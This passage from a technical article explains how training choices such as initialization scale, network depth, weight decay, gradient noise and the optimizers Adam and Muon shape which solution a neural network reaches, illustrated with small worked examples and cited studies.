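At time 2, the network computes almost exactly the rank-one matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), so each output is about 1.5 times the sum of the inputs. The loss then levels off near another saddle until the weaker direction has grown enough to reduce it noticeably. The stronger direction reaches half its target at time 1.33 and the weaker one at 3.45. Each tenfold reduction of the starting strength widens this gap by 0.77, so smaller starting strengths produce longer plateaus.

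Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations that didn't meet its assumption about the initial weights. The data were 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random initial weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. Networks with a tanh nonlinearity did too, although the researchers expected this to depend on the task. The learning order also depends on the update rule. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that a simplified Muon learns all the directions at once.

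With whitened inputs and enough training, this order doesn't affect the final function, because only M fits the data. The order matters if training stops early or if the data don't determine the function.

### Depth and greedy low-rank learning

Matrix completion is a standard test of which solution gradient descent reaches when the training data don't determine one. The network is trained on some of the entries of a large table, and the product of its weight matrices has to fill in the rest. Infinitely many tables fit the known entries. Gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find one of low rank, even when the layers are wide enough to allow any rank.

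Extra layers strengthen this tendency. For n weight matrices, Saxe and colleagues' equation becomes

da/dt = n a^(2−2/n) (s − a).

With a single matrix, the power of a is zero, so every direction starts growing at once. With two matrices, a direction of strength 1 has a 100-fold speed advantage over one of strength 0.01, and with three the advantage is about 460-fold. In the example with target M, the weaker direction has grown to 14 times its starting strength when the stronger one is half learned. In a three-matrix network with the same starting strengths, the weaker direction has only tripled by that point.

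Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, showed that the same power of *a* governs singular values under other losses too, including those for matrix completion. They tested the effect of depth by completing random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With few observed entries, products of three or four matrices recovered the missing ones much more accurately than products of two, but all depths did well with more entries.

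These experiments also tested a 2017 conjecture by Gunasekar and co-authors that gradient flow from tiny weights finds the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). This has been proved for some special sets of measurements. But when Arora and colleagues gave the networks few entries of the matrix, the solutions had larger nuclear norms than the smallest-norm matrix and lower effective rank, a measure that discounts very small singular values.

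Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, proposed a procedure called greedy low-rank learning as a better description. It first uses gradient descent to search for the best rank-one matrix. If that matrix doesn't fit the data, the procedure adds a tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and continues at rank two, raising the rank in this way until the fit is perfect. For products of two matrices, Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows this path as the starting weights shrink to zero, provided that each stage has a unique direction of steepest descent and some technical conditions hold. The procedure is greedy because it chooses each direction without considering later stages, so it may not find the lowest-rank matrix that fits the data.

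They also built an example that refutes the nuclear-norm conjecture. In a symmetric 4-by-4 table, the known entries are 1 in row 1, column 3, and 100 in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3, along with their mirror images. One completion has rank two and a nuclear norm of 400. Another has rank one, because the entry in row i, column j is the product of the ith and jth numbers in the list 1, 100, 1, 100. Some of its filled-in entries are 10,000, and its nuclear norm is 20,002. Gradient flow from vanishingly small weights converges to the rank-one table. Whether that table is the simpler answer depends on the measure, since it has lower rank but much larger entries.

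Depth also makes the result more relevant to ordinary training. Li and colleagues found that with three or more matrices, gradient descent still matches the greedy procedure at larger starting weights than it does with two. This is because, as the growth figures for M show, the weaker direction hardly grows while the network learns the stronger one.

### When every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, asked whether any norm at all could describe what training minimizes. Their counterexample is a 2-by-2 matrix with 1 in both off-diagonal entries, 0 in the bottom-right entry, and the top-left entry missing. Any number fits the missing entry, and zero gives the smallest nuclear norm.

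The argument uses the determinant, which is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the two off-diagonal ones. When the weights are balanced, each singular value's rate of change contains a power of that singular value, so the value changes more slowly as it approaches zero and never crosses it. The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the singular values, so the determinant keeps its sign throughout training. If both weight matrices start at 0.1 times the identity, the determinant starts positive and stays positive, so training can't reach a perfect solution, because every perfect solution has determinant 0 − 1 = −1.

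As the off-diagonal entries approach 1, the product of the diagonal entries must stay above a number close to 1. So when the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, the top-left entry must be about 100 or more. As the network fits the data more closely, the top-left entry grows, and so does every norm of the matrix. The matrix also gets closer to a rank-one matrix, although no rank-one matrix fits the data exactly.

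The divergence depends on the start as well as the task, because a start with a negative determinant can reach an exact solution. The argument also holds without divergence. Replacing the known zero with a small nonzero number keeps the norms finite, but for any chosen norm, that number can be made small enough that the solution's norm is arbitrarily larger than necessary. Low rank describes these examples better than small norm does. Even so, Cohen and Razin point out that, under mild conditions, no modified loss for the product matrix reproduces the path that a balanced deep network takes. Therefore, no explicit penalty on the function exactly matches this kind of implicit bias.

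Weights can also grow without limit in classification. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied networks with one output that sort examples into two classes separable by a flat boundary. With a loss such as the logistic loss, increasing the size of the output on a correctly classified example always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Ji and Telgarsky proved that gradient flow drives the loss to zero if the starting loss is no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero.

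As the weights grow, the differences between them at the start matter less. If two single weights begin with a difference of squares of 3.99 and grow until the smaller is 10, the larger is 10.2. In the matrix case, the squares of all the singular values in a layer except the largest sum to less than a constant set by the initial weights. The largest grows without bound, so every layer approaches rank one relative to its size. The layers also align, so that each one reads from the single direction the previous layer writes to. In a three-layer example, Ji and Telgarsky showed two separate circles of data points flattening towards a line as they passed through the network. For the logistic loss and almost all datasets that meet a technical condition, the final boundary leaves the widest possible gap between the classes.

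### Lazy and rich training

With squared error, the size of the starting weights can determine whether training reorganizes the hidden layer. Suppose a network has one input, one output and 100 hidden neurons, and must return its input unchanged. Every incoming weight starts at c. Half of the outgoing weights start at c and half at −c, so the neurons' contributions cancel and the initial output is zero.

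If c = 1, gradient flow fits the data perfectly after changing each weight by about half a percent. Fifty neurons then add 50.5 times the input, the other fifty subtract 49.5 times the input, and the squared weights sum to about 200. If c = 0.01, the weights of the first fifty neurons grow 14-fold, to 0.14, while those of the other fifty shrink to 0.0007. The squared weights then sum to 2.0001, just above the minimum of 2.

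Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. In lazy training, small changes to many large weights can fit the data, so the hidden layer stays close to its random start. In rich training, the weights change by much more than their starting size, and the hidden layer takes its structure from the task. A lazy solution is harder to interpret because its function is a small difference between large contributions, as in the cancelling version of the copying network.

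Overall size is not the only thing that matters. Suppose that every singular direction starts with the same difference λ between the squares of its first-layer and second-layer strengths. The conservation law keeps λ fixed, and the learning equation becomes

da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) (s − a).

When λ is zero, this reduces to the equation with plateaus. When λ is large, the square root is nearly constant, and all directions approach their targets at almost the same rate. For the target M and λ = 10, both directions are nearly two-thirds learned by time 0.1. In the two-weight network's run from (2, 0.1) to (2.06, 0.49), learning occurs mostly in the second weight, which grows almost fivefold while the first grows by 3 percent.

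Dominé and colleagues' *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) studies exact learning dynamics in deep linear networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) write in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that it treats the relative scale of the layers as determining how strongly a network learns features. They also cite Kunin and co-authors among those who found that changing only the initialization can turn stage-like learning into a smooth decline in loss.

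Zhang, Saxe and Latham trained linear networks from large, low-rank starting weights plus a small random perturbation. When the starting rank was lower than the task required, the loss dropped quickly and then showed plateaus. When it matched the task, the loss fell smoothly, as in lazy training, yet the network ended with the low-rank weights typical of rich training. We therefore can't tell from the loss curve alone which kind of solution a network has reached.

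### Stages in nonlinear networks

The same 2025 work extends the account of plateaus beyond linear networks. It starts from the fact that a wide network contains the solutions of narrower ones. If a network with one hidden neuron has reached its best fit, adding a second neuron with all weights zero doesn't change the function, and the gradient stays zero. The wide network can therefore stall at the narrow network's best fit, which is usually a saddle. A wide network can also move between such points along paths where it behaves like a narrow one. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical.

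On this account, training moves from one saddle to the next and adds one or a few effective units each time. The added unit is a rank in linear networks, a kink in the function in ReLU networks, and a convolutional kernel (a small filter applied across the input) in convolutional networks. In attention models, it is an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a sequence. A function is "simple" here if a network with few units could compute it.

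Two mechanisms produce these stages. In linear networks, the data make some directions grow faster than others, and all the hidden neurons grow along the strongest direction together. In networks whose units depend on the square of their own weights, including a simplified form of attention, the random initial weights give one unit a head start, and it grows to full size while the rest remain small. In a rough model, dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99, when a unit that started at 0.005 has only reached 0.0099.

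Zhang, Saxe and Latham tested predictions that distinguish the two mechanisms. Making the target's singular values equal removed the plateaus between directions in linear networks, but not the plateaus in simplified attention. Adding units had little effect on linear networks. It shortened the plateaus in attention, because a larger random sample contains more units with nearly equal head starts.

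The saddles and the paths between them exist in deep networks too, but the analysis of how training moves along those paths covers only two-layer networks of particular kinds. Networks with the tanh nonlinearity start with rank-one weights, as linear ones do, but then generally leave the staged path. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that, along the best direction for the first escape from the saddle at zero, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. That is a factor of 2 in layer 16, so the preference for low rank is mild at this stage.

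### What a reader of the weights can recover

Much of a balanced linear network's function can be recovered from its first layer alone. The first weight matrix has the form W1 = R√S Vᵀ, so its singular values are the square roots of the function's strengths, and its input directions are the function's input directions. In a network trained on M, W1 has two active directions, the sum and the difference of the inputs, and squaring its singular values gives their strengths, 3 and 1. The same analysis fails on the cancelling version of the copying network, whose first layer has very unequal singular values even though the function scales all directions equally.

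What each neuron computes depends on the initial weights, because they determine the rotation R. If W1 and W2 both start at 0.01 times the identity, the copying network ends as the identity version. If W1 starts with rows (0.01, −0.01) and (0.01, 0.01), and W2 starts as its transpose, the network ends as the rotated version, although this start is also small and balanced.

If each starting weight is drawn independently from the same bell curve, every rotation of the hidden layer is equally likely. Gradient descent preserves the rotation at every step, so every rotation of the trained network is equally likely too. With many hidden neurons, the axes are extremely unlikely to line up with the singular directions. A network with 100 hidden neurons that has learned M will almost certainly have some of the sum and some of the difference in every neuron. On the plateau before it learns the difference,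 all 100 neurons carry the sum in varying amounts.

Even the singular directions have limits as units of explanation. When strengths are equal, as in the copying task, any set of perpendicular directions is as good as any other. When strengths differ, the directions are unique but may not match how a person would describe the task. For example, a person could accurately say that M returns twice each input plus the other one, without referring to its singular directions, the sum and difference of the inputs.

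Learning units one at a time could make single units readable in a network whose hidden units square a weighted sum of their inputs, which it cannot do in a linear network. Suppose the target is 3x1² + x2². One solution has a unit for x1 and a unit for x2. Another adds half the square of √3x1 + x2 to half the square of √3x1 − x2, which gives the same function but mixes both inputs in each unit. The solutions can therefore be rotated here too. But if the weights start small, units are learned one at a time, and the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the first unit fits best by responding to x1, which leaves mostly x2 for the second. Training should then end near the unmixed solution.

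## What do weight decay and gradient noise add?

Under gradient flow, a deep linear network keeps the imbalance between neighbouring layers and the rotation of the hidden layer that it started with. Ordinary training usually also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay) and estimates the gradient from small random batches, which adds noise. Either weight decay or gradient noise can erase the imbalance, but neither erases the rotation.

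### How weight decay erases the imbalance

Suppose the loss of a two-layer linear network includes the penalty γ(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²), where ‖W‖² is the sum of W's squared entries. Each layer's rate of change then gains a shrinking term:

dW1/dt = −W2ᵀG − 2γW1

dW2/dt = −GW1ᵀ − 2γW2

The terms with G still cancel when we subtract the rate of W2ᵀW2 from that of W1W1ᵀ. The imbalance D = W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2 therefore obeys

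dD/dt = −4γD,

so it shrinks in proportion to e^(−4γt). Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove this for any differentiable loss. With gradient noise and momentum (averaging over recent gradients), they find that the imbalance still decays exponentially until it is about as small as the noise.

In the two-weight network, the run from (2, 0.1) ended near (2.06, 0.49) without a penalty. With γ = 0.01, the weights fit the data in about one unit of time, which brings them close to that point, and then slide along the solution curve. The difference of their squares halves every 17 units, falling from 3.99 to 0.01 by time 150, and the weights end at (0.995, 0.995).

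Weight decay also removes weights that have no effect on the training loss. If an input is always zero in training, its weights receive no gradient, so they only shrink. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, give the formula for a model with a single layer of linear weights. After t steps of size η with decay strength λ, the solution is the starting weights scaled by (1 − ηλ)^t, plus a combination of training inputs. A neuron's incoming weights shrink in the same way if its outgoing weights stay at zero.

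### From squared weights to singular values

Once the layers are balanced, the penalty depends only on the function. To see why, let the product W2W1 have singular values s1, s2 and so on, with input directions vi and output directions ui. The first layer turns vi into a list of hidden values, pi = W1vi. The second layer's weights onto ui form another list of the same length, qi = W2ᵀui. The dot product of pi and qi is si. It can't exceed half the sum of their squared lengths, because the squared length of pi − qi is never negative. Adding up these inequalities for all directions gives

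s1 + s2 + … ≤ ½(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²).

The minimum-norm weights W1 = R√S Vᵀ and W2 = U√S Rᵀ make the two sides equal. The minimum of half the sum of the squared weights is therefore the nuclear norm of the product, provided the hidden layer is wide enough to represent the product. This minimum is 4 for the matrix M and 2 for the copying function, so the squared weights for copying must sum to at least 4.

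Kobayashi and colleagues trace this bound to a 2005 paper by Srebro and Shraibman. Kobayashi's team proves that every local minimum of the penalized loss is balanced. They also prove that the product of the weight matrices at such a minimum is a local minimum of the original loss plus 2γ times the nuclear norm, among matrices of the rank the hidden layer allows. Under gradient flow, the gap between the two penalized losses shrinks exponentially as long as the weights stay bounded, so the pressure towards low rank begins well before training converges.

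If the loss is ‖M − W2W1‖², the penalty lowers each singular value by γ and sets any smaller than γ to zero. With γ = 1, singular values of 3 and 1 become 2 and 0, and the network computes a rank-one matrix. The same penalty on a single matrix W would halve both values, to 1.5 and 0.5, and leave the rank at 2, so the drop in rank comes from applying the penalty to two factors.

Weight decay can favour a different solution from the one that small starting weights favour. In the 4-by-4 table with missing entries, gradient flow from tiny weights reached a rank-one completion with nuclear norm 20,002, although a rank-two completion has nuclear norm 400. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which for two balanced layers is 40,004 for the rank-one completion and 800 for the rank-two completion. With four hidden neurons and a small γ, the rank-one table isn't a local minimum of the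 penalized loss.

Adding layers makes the penalty more like the matrix's rank. With L balanced layers, the average squared norm of a layer is s1^(2/L) + s2^(2/L) + .... The table below gives this average for three matrices with the same nuclear norm.

| Singular values | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 4 | 2.52 | 1.32 |
| 3, 1 | 4 | 3.08 | 2.25 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 3.17 | 2.30 |

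With two layers, all three matrices receive the same penalty. With ten layers, the rank-two matrices receive a much larger penalty than the rank-one matrix, and the sizes of their singular values hardly affect it.

### What a small norm leaves open

Continuing to train the cancelling version of the copying network, with whitened inputs and a small penalty, reduces the sum of squared weights from 76 to just under 4. W1 ends up close to a rotation of about 18 degrees, with rows (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), instead of the identity. Training changes how much W1 stretches in each direction but not the directions themselves, so each hidden neuron still mixes both inputs.

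The penalty also gives training no reason to move between the identity, rotated and 100-neuron versions, which tie at the minimum of 4.

ReLU removes most of the freedom to rotate, but a neuron can still split. It can be replaced by k copies, each with the original incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights divided by √k. Each copy contributes 1/k of the original output, so the function stays the same. Each squared weight falls to 1/k of its old value but occurs k times, so the penalty also stays the same. For example, a neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 can become 100 neurons with weights of 0.1. The squares sum to 2 in both cases, but deleting one of the 100 neurons changes their combined output by only 1 percent.

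Gradient descent with weight decay doesn't merge the copies again. A copy with a tenth of the original weights receives a tenth of the original gradient, so each copy keeps its share of the output. A low sum of squared weights therefore doesn't imply few parts. The sum of absolute values, by contrast, increases with splitting. It rises from 2 to 20 when the neuron splits into 100, and for the copying network it is 4 in the identity version and 40 in the 100-neuron version.

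Splitting a neuron is easier to undo than a rotation, because the resulting neurons have incoming weights that are exact multiples of each other. Anyone who notices this can combine the neurons into one without changing the function.

### Does weight decay lower rank in trained networks?

*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) explains how weight decay affects rank in nonlinear networks. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column of error signals multiplied by a row of inputs, so its rank is at most one. A batch of B examples therefore gives an update of rank at most B. Weight decay shrinks the contribution of old updates, so the weights are approximately a sum of recent ones.

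The theorem assumes that the size of the weight matrix converges. If it does, the matrix is within a relative error ε of one with rank at most B log(2/ε)/(2ηλ), where B is the batch size, η the learning rate and λ the decay strength. This bound does not depend on the data or the network's width, but it is loose. For a network of width 10,000 trained with batches of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.008, the bound is about 7,100 when ε is 0.3. With batches of 128 and a decay of 0.0005, it would be about 2.4 million, which does not restrict a layer of ordinary size.

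The experiments give better evidence. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They measured each layer's rank by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the layer's largest one. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on rank. The pattern also appeared in other architectures, including a small vision transformer. The benefit for test accuracy was slight.

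Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, study a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output and squared error, trained with constant weight decay. They prove that the first weight matrix is close to rank one if the penalized gradient is nearly zero on every possible batch. Under that assumption, swapping one example in a batch for another can't change the gradient much, so every example must contribute nearly the same gradient. A network with a rank-one first layer responds to only one direction in its input, so a network that solves a task depending on two directions can't meet the assumption, even if its average gradient is zero.

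Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori assume only that the full penalized gradient is zero. Under this condition, they prove that every hidden weight matrix in a deep linear classifier with one output has rank one. For a class of nonlinear networks that includes those with powers of ReLU, they prove an upper bound on the average effective rank that tightens as weight decay increases. This bound holds even if the network classifies badly, so low rank alone is not evidence that a network has found the structure of its task.

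The two-layer calculation applies directly to two pairs of matrices in each attention head of a language model, because no nonlinearity separates the matrices in either pair. The product of the query and key matrices determines which positions the head reads from, and the product of the value and projection matrices determines what it copies.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters using AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to make up 95 percent of their sum. Setting the attention layers' decay to 0.1, a common value for large models, noticeably reduced this fraction compared with no decay. With the decay elsewhere fixed at 0.1, raising the attention decay from 0 to 0.1 improved perplexity (a measure of prediction error) only slightly, from 11.72 to 11.67, and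 a decay of 0.25 gave 11.70.

They also examined the weights of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The query and key weights were close to balanced, and half the sum of their squared entries almost equalled the nuclear norm of their product. This agrees with the theory, although balance alone doesn't prove that weight decay caused it.

Larger experiments found a weaker effect at the usual weight decay of 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports on models trained with the OLMo-2 and Llama-2 architectures, with up to 4 billion parameters. In OLMo-2 models with about a billion parameters, a decay of 0.1 left the query-key and value-projection products near full rank, the highest rank that a head's width allows. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank.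 In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product stayed almost constant up to a decay of 1.0. Beyond that, both the rank and the models' performance collapsed.

The amount of training may explain part of this. The shorter OLMo-2 runs took about 14,000 steps at an average learning rate near 0.0002. In those runs, a decay of 0.1 alone would shrink the random starting weights by only about a quarter, while a decay of 1.0 would shrink them by about 96 percent. But the released OLMo-2 model, which trained for much longer, also has attention matrices near full rank. Han and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate schedule matters too, because a different schedule gave lower ranks at the same decay.

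The same models offer some evidence that decay makes information easier to extract. Han and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the topic or sentiment of a text from a layer's activations. At every layer, accuracy was generally higher in models with stronger decay. However, a linear classifier can combine all the neurons in a layer, so it works equally well whether one neuron encodes the topic or a thousand encode it jointly.

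### Why gradient noise favours some perfect fits

The average gradient can be zero even when individual examples have nonzero gradients. Suppose the inputs of the two-weight network are 1 and −1, and each label has a random error with variance σ². At a point on the solution curve, the squared slopes of a single example's loss add up to 4σ²(w1² + w2²) on average. This is 8σ² at (1, 1) and about 40,000σ² at (100, 0.01), so the weights jitter far more at the second solution.

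Finite steps also shrink the difference w1² − w2² slightly whenever an example has an error, and this drift stops if the network fits every example exactly. Noisy labels keep producing errors even after the network has learned the right function, so the difference keeps shrinking. With single-example batches, a learning rate of 0.1 and label errors of typical size 0.1, it halves about every 1,700 steps.

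The point (1, 1) is also the flattest on the solution curve, because the loss's curvatures along the two weight axes are 2w2² and 2w1². *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) reviews several results of this kind. Barrett and Dherin showed that SGD acts approximately as if the loss included a penalty on gradient size. Blanc and co-authors, and Damian and co-authors, proved that label noise biases SGD towards minima whose curvatures have a small sum.

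This bias has the same limitations as weight decay. If the copying network has whitened inputs and independent label errors of equal size, the average squared gradient is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Noise then disfavours the cancelling version but not the rotated or 100-neuron version, much as it does when added directly to the weights. Splitting a ReLU neuron into k scaled copies also leaves the average squared gradient unchanged.

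### Stochastic collapse

Noise can also remove working parts of a network. Under SGD, as under gradient descent, neurons with identical weights stay identical, and a neuron whose weights and bias are all zero stays at zero if its nonlinearity maps zero to zero. Chen and colleagues show that noise can draw the weights into these configurations, which they call invariant sets.

The attraction arises because the noise gets weaker as the weights approach the set. For example, if each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, the weight typically shrinks to about half a percent of its starting size in 100 steps. This happens even though the average factor is 1.05, because one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9. Noise has the same effect near an invariant set, and the noise gets stronger as the ratio of learning rate to batch size increases. Strong enough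 noise can hold the weights at a saddle or even at a local maximum of the loss.

Chen and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear network, assuming whitened inputs, balanced weights, starting directions that match the data, and noise with a particular structure. In a continuous approximation of SGD, the network never learns a direction whose strength is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the size of the noise. If this threshold is 2, a network trained on M learns the direction with strength 3 and suppresses the one with strength 1. Lowering the learning rate later allows the weaker direction to grow, but this takes a long time because it starts very close to zero.

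They looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, after replacing ReLU with a smoother function. Many layers contained large groups of neurons with almost the same incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons, while batch size had a more complicated effect. Training longer at a high learning rate also reduced the number of distinct neurons and improved test accuracy after the rate dropped.

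When a neuron collapses to zero, someone reading the weights has one fewer part to explain. Neurons that become identical reduce the number of independent weights, but they all remain active, like the copies of a split neuron.

### Noise can align different networks

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that the penalty from gradient noise can determine much more about the hidden layers than balance does. The hypothesis is that large models trained on related data represent it in similar ways. The paper studies deep linear networks placed between fixed invertible matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger model. Two such networks may have different depths, widths and starting weights, and each may receive its own invertible transformation of the same inputs.

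The theorem states that every hidden layer of either network has the same table of dot products between examples, apart from a scale factor. It makes several assumptions:

- Both networks are wide enough to fit the target function, which is linear.
- The labels contain random errors that are independent of the inputs and affect every output direction.
- Both networks reach a perfect fit with the smallest possible average squared gradient.

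The last assumption approximates SGD with a very small learning rate. The proof describes the solutions that minimize this approximate objective, but doesn't show that SGD converges to them. *Neural Thermodynamics*, the 2025 paper that introduced the theorem, reports an experiment in which two six-layer linear networks trained separately on randomly transformed handwritten digits became aligned in every pair of layers.

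Weight decay breaks this alignment. Suppose one two-layer network receives x1 and x2, another receives x1 and 4x2, and both must output x1 and x2. With weight decay and no noise, the hidden layer represents x1 and x2 in the first network and x1 and 2x2 in the second, up to rotation. With label errors of equal size and no decay, the theorem gives x1 and x2 for both, up to rotation and scale.

Ziyin and Chuang list other conditions that break the result, including transformed labels, networks stuck at saddles, and errors that depend on the input. If the inputs have very unequal scales, the aligned solution can also be so sharp that SGD becomes unstable before reaching it. They report that alignment in real nonlinear models is only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect.

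Even perfect alignment leaves each hidden layer free to rotate, and it can leave some layers doing almost nothing. Weight decay divides the function's stretching equally among the layers, but in the aligned solution the first and last layers do all the stretching. In a six-layer network, the four weight matrices between them only rotate and rescale their inputs.

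## Do Adam and Muon choose different solutions from gradient descent?

Weight decay and gradient noise do not determine the rotation of a hidden layer because gradient descent treats all rotations alike. Adam treats them differently because it rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Muon, like gradient descent, treats rotations alike, but it changes the order in which a network learns. These differences matter because developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. Most use Adam or its variant AdamW, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, was trained with a version of Muon.

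### Three ways to turn a gradient into a step

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of its recent slopes (m) and one of their squares (v). If g is the current slope, each step makes three changes:

m ← β1 m + (1 − β1) g

v ← β2 v + (1 − β2) g²

w ← w − η m/(√v + ε)

The constants β1 and β2 set how quickly old slopes fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, so on the first step m/√v is g/|g|, and every weight moves by η however steep its slope. Later, a weight whose slope keeps the same sign still moves by about η. A weight whose slope keeps changing sign moves less, because positive and negative slopes cancel in m but not in v.

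AdamW also subtracts ηλw at each step, where λ is the weight decay strength. If the decay were instead a penalty in the loss, its gradient would be part of g, and Adam would rescale it along with the rest of g.

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It adds the new gradient G to a decaying sum of earlier ones, B ← βB + G. It then takes the singular value decomposition B = USVᵀ and sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so the update is W ← W − ηUVᵀ. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, because an exact decomposition at every step would take too long. Users typically train biases and embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) with Adam instead.

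Without their running averages, Adam and Muon are both forms of steepest descent, which takes the step of size 1 that would lower the loss most, as estimated from the current gradient. Which step that is depends on how we measure size. The table shows the result when the gradient is the matrix M, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Method | Measure of step size | Step to subtract | Rate of decrease |
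|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Frobenius norm | (0.63, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.63) | 3.16 |
| Sign descent (simplified Adam) | Largest entry | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 6 |
| Spectral descent (simplified Muon) | Largest singular value | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4 |

Gradient descent moves in proportion to M's singular values, so it moves three times as far along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). Spectral descent moves equally far along both. Sign descent changes every entry by the same amount, which here gives a rank-one step with no movement along (1, −1).

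### The margin that each method maximizes

Under the logistic loss, a classifier's weights can grow without limit, so only their direction can converge. The margin measures how good a direction is. It is the lowest score any example receives for its correct class, divided by the norm of the weights (or by the norm to the power L in a network with L layers).

Each form of steepest descent tends to increase the margin defined by its own norm. Gunasekar and co-authors proved this for linear classifiers in 2018. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, such as ReLU networks without biases or skip connections. The proof assumes infinitely small steps. A smoothed version of the margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy. If the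 weights settle on a direction, that direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, but it may not give the largest margin.

A linear classifier with one training example, the input (3, 1), shows the difference. Gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 1) at every step, while sign descent moves them along (1, 1). Scaled to length 1, the first direction gives the example a score of 3.16 and the second gives 2.83. Scaled so that the largest weight is 1, the first gives 3.33 and the second gives 4. Sign descent weights both features equally because its norm is the size of the largest weight, so raising the smaller weight doesn't increase the norm until the two are equal. Spectral descent moves in the same direction as gradient descent here, because a matrix with one row has a single singular value, equal to the row's length.

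### What AdamW's weight decay does

If a weight's gradient never changes sign, sign descent moves the weight by η at each step, while AdamW's weight decay pulls it back by ηλ|w|. The two balance when |w| = 1/λ. Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that the same limit applies to AdamW. If full-batch AdamW converges, it ends at a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the original loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. If the loss is convex, this point is the constrained minimum. The theorem requires β1 ≤ β2 and a learning rate that never rises but whose sum over all steps is infinite. Xie and Li also construct a case with β1 > β2 in which AdamW converges to a point that does not satisfy the first-order conditions.

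Decay doesn't affect a solution that lies within the limit. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)². With λ = 0.5, AdamW ends at 2, the largest value allowed. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10 and AdamW ends at exactly 3. Adding a penalty of λw²/2 to the loss would instead give 2.4 for λ = 0.5 and 2.86 for λ = 0.1.

When λ = 0.1, all four versions of the copying network are within the limit, including the cancelling one, whose largest weight is 4. The theorem therefore doesn't single out the minimum-norm versions, whereas a penalty on squared weights would. However, Kobayashi and colleagues found that AdamW's weight decay lowered the rank of attention layers in language models. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover random batches or training that stops before it converges.

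### Does Adam end up like gradient descent?

Researchers have reached different conclusions about which margin Adam maximizes in the long run, depending on whether they include ε. Wang and co-authors included it and concluded in 2021 that Adam maximizes the same margin as gradient descent. As the loss approaches zero, so do the slopes, until √v is much smaller than ε. Adam then divides every slope by nearly the same constant, which amounts to gradient descent with momentum. But ε is usually around 10⁻⁸ and has little effect for most of training. In 2024, Zhang and co-authors left it out and proved that, if the learning rate decays, Adam maximizes the largest-entry margin of a linear classifier, as sign descent does.

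The answer also depends on how the learning rate changes during training. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study the same class of networks as Tsilivis and colleagues. They set ε to zero, make the learning rate proportional to t^α, where t is time, and find three regimes.

| α in a network with L layers | α with three layers | What Adam maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/L − 1 | Below −0.67 | Largest-entry margin |
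| From 1/L − 1 to 1/L − 1/2 | −0.67 to −0.17 | Largest-entry margin, if the gradient settles on a direction with no zero entries |
| Above 1/L − 1/2 | Above −0.17 | A margin based on a weighted sum of squares, with weights that depend on the run |

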